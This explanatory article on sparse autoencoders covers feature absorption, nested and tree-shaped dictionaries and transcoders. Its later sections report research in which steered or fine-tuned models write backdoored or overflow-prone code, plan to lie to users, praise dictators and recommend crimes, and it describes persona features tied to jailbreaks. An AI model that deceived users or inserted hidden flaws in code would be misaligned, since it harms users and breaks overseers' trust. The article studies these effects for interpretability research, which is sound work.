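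A concept without its own feature can still be present in the copy. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A rare element may lack a feature because Claude represents it weakly, or because the autoencoder seldom saw it. The team's frequency counts can't separate these explanations, because the autoencoders learned from text much like Claude's training data. The London boroughs point towards the second explanation, since Claude can list them all.

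The frequency rule probably explains some of the splitting too. A San Francisco topic that appears once in 5 million tokens is too rare to get its own feature in the 1M dictionary but common enough to get one in the 34M dictionary.

### Why the training loss favours merged features

Frequency helps explain when a narrow feature appears, but it doesn't explain why the broad feature should change when it does. The reason is the sparsity penalty. Take two directions of length one at right angles, $p$ for "starts with S" and $c$ for the word "short". The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is

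$$x = p + c$$

If the dictionary has one feature for each direction, both fire at strength 1, and the penalty is $(1 + 1)\lambda = 2\lambda$. The dictionary could instead have a single feature for "short" with the unit-length direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the two. This feature rebuilds $x$ exactly at strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is about $0.59\lambda$ lower with no loss of accuracy.

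For this to work, the general feature must be off on "short" and on for other words that start with S. An encoder row of $p - c$ achieves that, because it gives 1 on a word whose activation is $p$ and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short". Anyone who looks at the general feature's strongest examples will label it "starts with S", but the label will be wrong for "short", where the feature is off. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect "feature absorption".

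Training can reach this arrangement gradually. Let the specific feature point along $c + \delta p$, scaled to length one, where $\delta$ is the share of the general direction that it has taken over:

| $\delta$ | General feature on "short" | Specific feature on "short" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The copy is exact in every row, so only the penalty changes the loss. The penalty is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which keeps falling as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which they don't scale the merged direction back to length one, so their penalty falls from 2 to 1. With the usual scaling, the penalty still falls, but by less.

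Splitting is the same process carried further. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for punctuation and gains separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new feature can include the punctuation direction, so once they cover every common mark, the general feature is almost never needed. It may disappear from the dictionary even if the model uses "punctuation mark" as a concept.

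The TopK design drops the sparsity penalty but is still prone to absorption, because a merged feature takes up one of the $k$ places where two separate features would take up two. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a TopK-style autoencoder they trained on artificial data.

Their other artificial experiments show that absorption is strongest when one concept strictly implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S", and milder when the link is looser. They built activations from four perpendicular directions and trained an autoencoder with four features. When the directions appeared independently, it recovered all four. When the second direction could appear only with the first, the first feature stopped firing wherever the second was present. When the second direction appeared without the first 5% of the time, the first feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67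 instead of 1.

### The letter S and the word "short"

Detecting absorption in a real model requires knowing when a feature should fire. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word because it is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few example words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations) and compared it with features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models.

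No dictionary had features that matched the probes. In layer 3, in a dictionary of about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, is 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

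Feature 1085 also carries the missing information about the letter. The cosine similarity between its direction and the probe's (their dot product when both have length one) is only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 fires on other words, which makes up the difference. Ablating it lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while the effect of every other feature was well below 0.5. When the researchers removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared, so feature 1085 affected spelling only through the part that represents S.

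Some splitting is less harmful than absorption. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, one feature fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Using both features instead of one to detect words starting with L raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. Anyone looking for "starts with L" can find both features and combine them. With absorption, the words that the main feature misses are scattered across features for individual words, and examining the main feature doesn't show where they are.

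To count cases of absorption, the researchers first found the feature, or group of split features, that best tracked each letter. They then collected the words for which none of these features was active but the probe was correct, and estimated the effect of ablating each feature that was active. They counted a word as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeded every other's by at least 1 and that feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

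Every dictionary tested showed absorption, including several hundred public ones and some trained for the study on small Qwen and Llama models. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The measured rate is probably too low, because the count leaves out words where several features share the absorbed direction or where the main feature fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model writes its answer.

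First letters are an extreme case because spelling is fixed, so a word always implies its first letter. The artificial experiments suggest that absorption should be weaker for looser relations. "Golden Gate Bridge" usually implies "San Francisco", for example, but people also write about the bridge's paint or engineering. Still, absorption is a plausible reason for two earlier results, the Arabic-script feature that doesn't fire on the prefix "al-" and the drop in average sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured in wider dictionaries.

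### Whether dictionaries contain basic units

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a set of features canonical, meaning that it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature is made of smaller ones). They argue that small dictionaries are incomplete and that large ones are not atomic.

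The researchers test completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If an added feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the model's activations, it carries information that the dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the dictionary already had that information and now includes it twice. They trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Added features tended to improve the reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and to worsen it otherwise.

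By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smallest dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher when that feature is active than when it is inactive, compared with a difference of 0.29 for the dictionary that contains the feature. The new features are the counterpart of Claude's earthquake features, and they show that part of a small dictionary's error comes from concepts it lacks altogether.

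The remaining features resemble ones in the smaller dictionary, and some resemble several of them, which simple splitting wouldn't produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. Using fewer features at once lowers the sparsity penalty, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

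To test whether such combinations can be split into parts, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. This meta-autoencoder has 2,304 features and uses about four for each direction. It splits a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It splits a rugby feature into sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Absorption would produce the letter parts, because a feature for one word takes on the direction for its first letter.

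It is less clear whether the larger features are only combinations. The meta-autoencoder explains 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of the variation between features is unexplained, perhaps including whatever separates Einstein from other German physicists. In a further test, GPT-4o-mini read the labels of a feature's parts and had to pick the matching feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, and it is easy to tell Einstein from, say, an unrelated phrase about cooking. A choice between Einstein and Max Planck would have been more informative.

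The stronger evidence is that the parts resemble features of a small dictionary. When the researchers replaced each part with the most similar feature from an ordinary dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations, the decomposition became only slightly worse. Two methods trained on different data therefore produced similar directions. The work covers only two small models, and its largest dictionary is far smaller than those for Claude. Within that range, adding features made dictionaries more complete but less atomic, so no size satisfied both conditions.

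### Training several sizes at once

If each size has its own weakness, one response is to train several together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this with nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. Their main version has 65,536 features. The first 2,048 must copy the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the copy that uses only the first $m$ features, the error term becomes

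$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2, \qquad m \in \{2048,\ 6144,\ 14336,\ 30720,\ 65536\}$$

The word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose there are only two sizes, with the general S feature in the small dictionary and the specific feature only in the large one. If the general feature fires on "short", the small dictionary's copy is $p$, and its squared error is 1. If the general feature is silent, the copy is zero and the error is 2. Absorption still lowers the penalty by 0.59, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7, far more than the 0.00003 that Chanin and colleagues used in their artificial experiments.

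On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary whose TopK limit applies on average across tokens. The ordinary dictionary also spread each first letter over about three features, while the nested one used one. The nested dictionary's directions overlapped less, which suggests that fewer of its features combine concepts as in the blue-square example. Its features also did better in tests that remove one concept and check that others remain. As the nested dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most of these scores improved or held steady, while those of other designs often got worse.

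In a smaller case, the researchers trained ordinary dictionaries on a four-layer model that writes children's stories. The dictionary with 300 features had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names. The dictionary with 1,000 features had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general feature no longer fired on "Lily". A nested dictionary of 25,000 features had both the specific features and a general one with no such exceptions.

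The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues put its copies back into the model, the model's predictions were about as good as with the ordinary dictionary, at least when many features were active. They conclude that absorption and splitting come from a short-sighted training objective and aren't built into the method. The first-letter results support this conclusion. However, the researcher still chooses the five sizes, and therefore the number of levels of detail. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the nested design doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same features.

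### Trees and graphs of features

A nested dictionary puts general features before specific ones, but it doesn't record which specific feature belongs under which general one. The usual way to find such pairs is to look for a "child" feature that fires only when its "parent" does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test isn't enough. In one of the paper's dictionaries, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" is also weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires, so the test wrongly treats the party feature as a child of the time feature. Another feature has no visible meaning but fires on 20% of all tokens, so it would count as the parent of a great many others.

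Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the child's concept, and require the parent's and child's directions to align with the probe's direction. The time feature fails this test as a parent of political parties, but passes it for two narrower time features. They also build the tree into their autoencoder, so a child can fire only when its parent does. On GPT-2 Small, this autoencoder found considerably more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka dictionaries did. It also reconstructed activations more accurately and had similarly low absorption.

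They also tested the method of Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. This method gave the most accurate copies but did worse than an ordinary TopK dictionary on both splitting and absorption, so again a better copy didn't mean better features. The tree leaves more dead features than other designs, and some of its branches still fail the second condition.

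A tree also allows each feature only one parent, but a feature for Einstein could belong under both "scientist" and "German". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lets each feature have no parent, one or several. The method compares whole sets of parents, so it tests "scientist" and "German" together against either alone, other sets and no parent. It also checks that the child improves the copy beyond what its parents provide, which rules out duplicates.

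The method then uses these links to undo absorption during training. It splits a child's direction into a part along its parents and a remainder, and returns the first part to the parents. In the example above, the merged feature fires at $\sqrt{2}$ along $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. Returning the $p$ part restores the general feature to strength 1 and leaves a feature for "short" alone, also at strength 1. Shen and colleagues report that this substantially reduced absorption, and that the method recovered every parent set in an artificial test where the true parents were known. They also report that its features had stronger effects than ordinary ones when they steered or ablated them. Nobody knows the true parents in a language model, so the evidence there has to come from tests like steering and ablation.

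### Is there a right level of detail?

The number of San Francisco features depends on the size of the dictionary, so it can't be the number of concepts Claude has for the city. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. Based on results of this kind, they advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. On that view, neither one San Francisco feature nor eleven is the correct number, and the choice between them depends on the task.

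The experiment on "short" suggests a less arbitrary way to choose the unit, based on how the model uses the information. When Gemma names a word's first letter, the part of feature 1085 that matters is the direction it shares with every other word that starts with S. "Starts with S" is therefore the right unit for spelling, even if the dictionary has no clean feature for it. In a sentence about someone's height, the meaning of "short" matters instead. A model can use the same activation at several levels of detail, and a dictionary of a given size may show only some of them.

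The same standard would apply to the eleven San Francisco features. If ablating each one changed Claude's output differently, Claude would be using the distinctions between them. If ablating several of them had the same effect, the distinctions between those features would affect the dictionary's training loss, but Claude would not be using them.

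## Bugs, unsafe code and bad intent: which features tell them apart

A programmer can leave a security hole in a program by mistake or on purpose, and the code may look the same either way. If a language model represents flawed code separately from the wish to do harm, a researcher could in principle check which of the two is active. On the code side, Templeton and colleagues found one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for errors in code, one for unsafe code and one for backdoors. Most of the evidence on intent comes from later experiments, in which researchers trained models on harmful examples and compared their features before and after.

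### One bug in three languages

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a Python function that adds two arguments, `left` and `right`, but returns `left + rihgt`. Feature 1M/1013764 fires almost continuously once the misspelt name appears. On that evidence the label could be "mistakes in Python", "typos" or "errors in code", so they tried inputs on which these labels disagree:

| Input | Does it fire? | Label this rules out |
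|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme | Yes | Mistakes in Python only |
| "Turn rihgt" in a set of English directions | No | Typos in general |
| Division by zero in Python | Yes | Typos in code only |
| A call that asks for a message to repeat −1 times | Yes | Typos in code only |

In ordinary text, the feature also fires on array overflows, attempts to add a string to an integer, and false assertions such as `1==2`. The team concluded it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but they didn't establish that it covers every kind. They suspect many other features represent particular kinds of error.

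The researchers then clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum, and Claude continued a correct program with an invented error message that included line numbers. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum, Claude read the misspelled program and answered 3, which is what the program would have printed without the bug. When they added an empty Python prompt at the end, Claude rewrote the function with the correct spelling. They call this last result delicate because it depends on the details of the prompt.

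Setting the feature to −5 times its maximum goes further than ablating it, which would set it to zero. Features are never negative in ordinary use, so this setting probably pushes the model's activations outside the range that normal text produces. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude would overlook the bug if the feature were at zero.

### Unsafe code and backdoors

The team found the unsafe code feature, 1M/570621, by training a linear classifier to separate a small set of secure and vulnerable programs using feature activity. The labels in such a set show whether the code is vulnerable, not why someone wrote it that way, so there was no particular reason to expect this search to find a feature for motive.

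The feature fires on code with security holes, on abstract discussion of security holes, and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. With the feature set to 5 times its maximum, Claude wrote a short C program that copies text into newly reserved memory. C marks the end of a text with an extra zero byte, and the program reserved no room for that byte, so the copy ran one byte past the end of the reserved memory. This is a buffer overflow, a common source of security holes. The program also never released the memory. Without steering, Claude wrote the same program correctly.

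Many programmers have made that one-byte mistake by accident, and an attacker could make it deliberately, so the steering result doesn't show whether the feature represents carelessness or malice. The texts that activate it don't show this either, because a lecture on preventing overflows, a beginner's program and a piece of sabotage could all activate it. The feature also shares a subject, overflows, with the code error feature.

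The backdoor feature, 34M/1385669, comes closer to intent, because a backdoor is a hidden way into a system that someone has deliberately put there. The feature fires on discussions of backdoors and on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for software that secretly records keystrokes, and jewellery with a USB drive inside. These images look different, but each involves a concealed device or program. When the team turned the feature up, Claude wrote a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it, with a variable named `socket_backdoor`. But a security researcher warning people about a backdoor is also discussing backdoors, so the feature may represent concealment as a subject, whether the writer is for or against it.

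Templeton and colleagues present these as three different features. Two were already separate in the smallest dictionary, and the third comes from the largest. They aren't the result of a single "bad code" feature splitting into code and intent parts, the way the San Francisco feature split in larger dictionaries.

### The same code with a different purpose

A better way to isolate intent is to keep the code fixed and change the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues did this in 2025, in the experiment that introduced the term "emergent misalignment". They fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small specialised dataset. It had 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The code came originally from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 study of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave only when a trigger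 appears. Templeton and colleagues adapted the examples for their classifier from the same study.

The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a wider set of 48 chosen in advance. The 6% figure is less well known but is a fairer guide to how often such answers appear.

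The control used the same vulnerable code, but the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. Nadaf reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it didn't arise at all, either in this control or in one with secure code.

So insecure code alone didn't produce the effect. An assistant who gives a teacher the flawed example she asked for is being helpful, while one who slips the same flaw into a stranger's program is either careless or hostile. Models trained on these two kinds of example generalised differently, which suggests that training changed something related to the writer's apparent character. But this evidence comes from behaviour and doesn't show what changed inside the model.

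### Comparing features before and after training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for that change in GPT-4o, whose activations they could access because they worked at OpenAI. They trained a TopK dictionary of 2.1 million features, with 64 active per token, on the middle layer of the base model, the version before any training as a chat assistant. They then applied it to the assistant before and after fine-tuning.

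Their datasets covered much more than code. For health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training on wrong answers in any of these subjects produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

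For each feature $i$, the team computed

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ before}},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average activation over 44 test conversations with prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They numbered the features by the size of the increase, averaged over several misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

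To find which of these affect behaviour, they steered the original GPT-4o with each one, at first using a vector 0.4 times as long as a typical activation. They took the 40 features with the strongest effect, tuned the strength for each so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept ten. Adding these features makes the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them makes the misaligned models behave better.

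### The toxic persona

The most effective of them is feature #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona". In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen who joke about firing on mansions. In conversations with chatbots, it activates on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. It responds most to jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation is higher on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt about 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak that uses other tricks 93% of the time.

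Feature #10 often fires on individual words that have no obvious connection with cruelty. It seems to track who is speaking over a long stretch of text, so the team calls it a persona feature. When they turned it up, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain, and when asked for one wish, it chose unlimited control over everyone's lives.

Six of the other nine features relate directly or loosely to sarcasm. One fires on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on descriptions of what not to do. The link makes sense, since people who recommend reckless things in ordinary writing are often joking.

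The features also have different effects. Steering with #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. A single "bad intent" feature would not produce this pattern. At this dictionary's level of detail, GPT-4o has several directions associated with different kinds of bad character.

Wang and colleagues propose that training on insecure code or bad car advice activates a villain because the base model learned many characters from its training text, and turning up a suitable one makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely. The same character influences answers on other subjects, so the change spreads to them. To test whether turning up a character has the first effect, they steered the original model towards feature #10 and measured how well it then predicted each dataset. Steering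 improved its predictions on every set of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost every set of correct advice. Training could therefore reduce the loss by raising this one feature, although the test doesn't show that it does.

Another experiment fits the same account. The team trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, by reinforcement learning, which gave it a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. When the score rewarded insecure code or bad advice, the model again became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or similar characters. A score carries far less information than thousands of model-written examples, so the training is unlikely to have created a malicious persona from scratch.

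In mixtures of good and bad data, feature #10 also became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code were bad. The increase in #10 also separated all the misaligned models the team examined from all the aligned ones. This is promising, but the team had used many of these models to help choose the feature.

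Retraining gave the clearest sign that a model can lose most of its general misalignment and still keep some of its habit of writing insecure code. The team took a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it briefly on good data. After 35 steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and after 35 steps on good health advice, 0.5% were. At the end of the longer runs, though, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

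### Four open models

The study is hard to repeat exactly because GPT-4o's weights and this dictionary are held inside OpenAI. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar comparison on four open models with public dictionaries. They used subtly harmful answers about medicine, law and security instead of insecure code, so their study tests the persona account more than the original code experiment.

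They compare a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with one fine-tuned on good answers to questions from the same field, rather than with the original model. This excludes features that change equally under both kinds of training. Suppose a feature for drug names rises from 0.1 to 0.8 after any medical training. It would rank highly in a comparison with the original model, but its difference between the two fine-tuned models is zero.

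Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, and features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had no visible connection with harm, so the researchers chose about 30 candidates per model by reading the labels. About a fifth of these made the well-behaved version misaligned. The strongest in each model had these effects, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent:

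| Model | Label of the strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

The last column shows the highest result from the three datasets. In the full results, only the two Gemma features beat fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues' summary gives slightly lower figures for Llama and Qwen, and by those figures Llama's feature would also beat fine-tuning.

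To check whether a strong push along almost any direction could break a model's good behaviour, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, drawn at random from the same 200. On average, these produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen candidates. The labels were therefore useful for finding features that matter, though most chosen features still did little. The size of a feature's increase didn't predict its effect when steered.

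The reverse intervention also worked in many cases. After medical training, turning up Llama's feature for claims to be an assistant cut its misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. Results were less consistent for the models trained on security answers. Some features that caused misalignment did not correct it when steered the other way, perhaps because fine-tuning had misaligned the model through other directions.

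### Flaws that nobody intended

If the persona account is right, vulnerable code written by honest programmers should have little effect, since it gives no sign of a hostile writer. Data from Wang and colleagues seem to support this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real public software, which another copy of GPT-4o had picked as the most insecure in a larger collection. The activation of feature #10 barely changed, and fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned once they excluded models that had become incoherent.

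This comparison can't establish whether the model distinguished accident from malice, because the datasets also differed in other ways. People wrote the vulnerable functions, which came without their surrounding code, whereas the original dataset consisted of model-written answers to requests. Other human-written datasets, including harmless ones, had much the same effect as the vulnerable functions.

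Vetter and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated their persona features, and found many about villains, domination and coercion. Fine-tuning on these texts, cleaned up and paired with suitable questions, didn't produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Since even villainous text had little effect in its human-written form, accidental bugs may have a weak effect more because of the form of the data than because they lack malice.

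The subject matter had some effect. Questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from random documents gave a rate of 4.0% in the same setting. Vetter and colleagues suggest that model-written examples connect a character the model already knows to the role of the assistant, but they leave open whether the format or the phrasing makes this possible.

### Identical code at the first training step

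The cleanest test would measure persona features in two models trained on the same insecure code, one with the teaching request and one without. Wang and colleagues compared insecure code with secure code, which differ in both the program and its apparent purpose. Nadaf, an independent researcher, came closer to this test, but he used measures other than dictionary features and studied only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

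For each test question, he took one misaligned reply and one aligned reply and computed the margin between them:

$$M = \log P(\text{misaligned reply}) - \log P(\text{aligned reply})$$

He then calculated how the first step of fine-tuning would change this margin. Although the code was identical, the version without the teaching request pushed the margin further towards the misaligned reply in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The purpose of the code therefore made a difference from the start, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two versions had in common. The direction of a first step on harmless chat data also lined up with the margin slightly better than the direction of a first step on insecure code.

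After 375 steps, the difference was no longer visible in the models' answers. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version between 4.5% and 8.0%. If anything, this reverses the order that Betley and colleagues found. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* notes that the original effect was most pronounced in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter coding model, so Nadaf's smaller general-purpose model may show it too weakly to detect. Still, the contrast that best separates intent from content did not carry over to this model's answers.

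Nadaf's other experiments support the idea that the relevant structure exists before any bad training. He had the unmodified model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects who is supposedly speaking. He reduced these differences to four directions for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

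When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing the shared directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf acknowledges that he may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all, and that his measure of narrow bad advice partly overlaps with his measure of broad misalignment. So this experiment doesn't separate the narrow behavior from the broad one as well as retraining on health advice did.

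Other researchers dispute the persona account or the way of testing it. Vetter and colleagues report that Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the effect by geometry, saying that training data spread misalignment when they activate features close to toxic ones. Some of the spread could then be a form of interference. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable, rather than only moving the assistant towards a bad one. It proposes fine-tuning on harmful data while holding the model's other characters in place, to see whether the assistant still changes. The standard test uses a few open-ended questions and a language model as judge. Gupta and colleagues (2026) criticise it as unrealistic and sensitive to arbitrary thresholds.

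### Representing harm and doing harm

Claude has a feature for secrecy that fires on passages about covert operations and on characters who must hide what they did. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 5 times its maximum, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. A feature that normally helps a model follow a spy story can evidently also make it deceive someone when researchers force it to be active. Similarly, GPT-4o's toxic persona feature was already present in the base model's activations before anyone fine-tuned the assistant on bad advice, and it fires in the ordinary assistant when a user pastes in something vile. Its activity alone doesn't show whether the bad character belongs to the user, a story or the assistant.

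Templeton and colleagues warned in 2024, writing about their own features, that there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". They didn't think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is, and thought it more useful to study when the features become active.

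## Transcoders: tracing a number comparison through GPT-2

When Claude's backdoor feature fires halfway through the model, earlier layers have added activity along that feature's direction. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that found the feature describes what an activation contains, but not how those layers computed it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a related kind of network, called a transcoder, to trace this computation. Their transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output through a few active features. They used it to study how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year.

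### Why an SAE can't explain an MLP layer

Suppose a researcher has one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, and wants to know which earlier features cause a given later feature to activate. The earlier features act through the layer's neurons, of which there are 3,072 in GPT-2 small. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of one earlier feature depends on which others are active.

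Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ is the strength of a feature for Polish surnames and $b$ is the strength of some other feature. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0 when $b$ is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when $b$ is 1. No single number therefore describes the surname feature's effect on this neuron, and a feature after the layer may combine thousands of such neurons.

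A researcher can still measure the link on one passage, for example by ablating the surname feature. But as Dunefsky and colleagues point out, that result doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames would have it in another passage. Averaging over many passages shows how strong the link is in general, but not how much it mattered in any one of them. Dunefsky's team wanted a method that shows both.

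### Imitating the layer

A transcoder's encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's. For an MLP input $x$, its features fire at strengths

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b)$$

and its prediction of the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{TC}(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i$$

The loss keeps the SAE's sparsity penalty but measures the error against the real layer's output:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

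The two networks therefore differ in what they have to match:

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | An activation | The input of an MLP layer |
| Must match | The same activation | The output of that layer |
| Encoder measures | Part of the activation | Part of the layer's input |
| Decoder adds | Part of the copy | Part of the layer's output |

A transcoder feature can detect one thing and write another, whereas an SAE feature has to write back roughly what it detected. A transcoder feature could therefore fire on the start year "32" and raise the scores of "33" and later years. It works like a small rule, with a condition in its encoder and a consequence in its decoder.

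A transcoder is structured like an MLP layer, but is much wider and sparser. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders with 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 24,576 features for GPT-2 small.

### One term from the input and one from the weights

The gain comes when a researcher follows the signal from one transcoder to another in a later layer. Let $r_j$ be the encoder row of a later feature $j$. That feature fires according to the dot product of $r_j$ with the residual stream, and the stream is a sum of everything the earlier layers have added. If the transcoder imitates an earlier MLP layer well enough, a researcher can replace that layer's part of the sum with $\sum_i z_i d_i$, plus a constant. The dot product then splits into one term for each earlier feature, and the contribution of feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

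$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot r_j)$$

The first factor is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input. The second depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every input.

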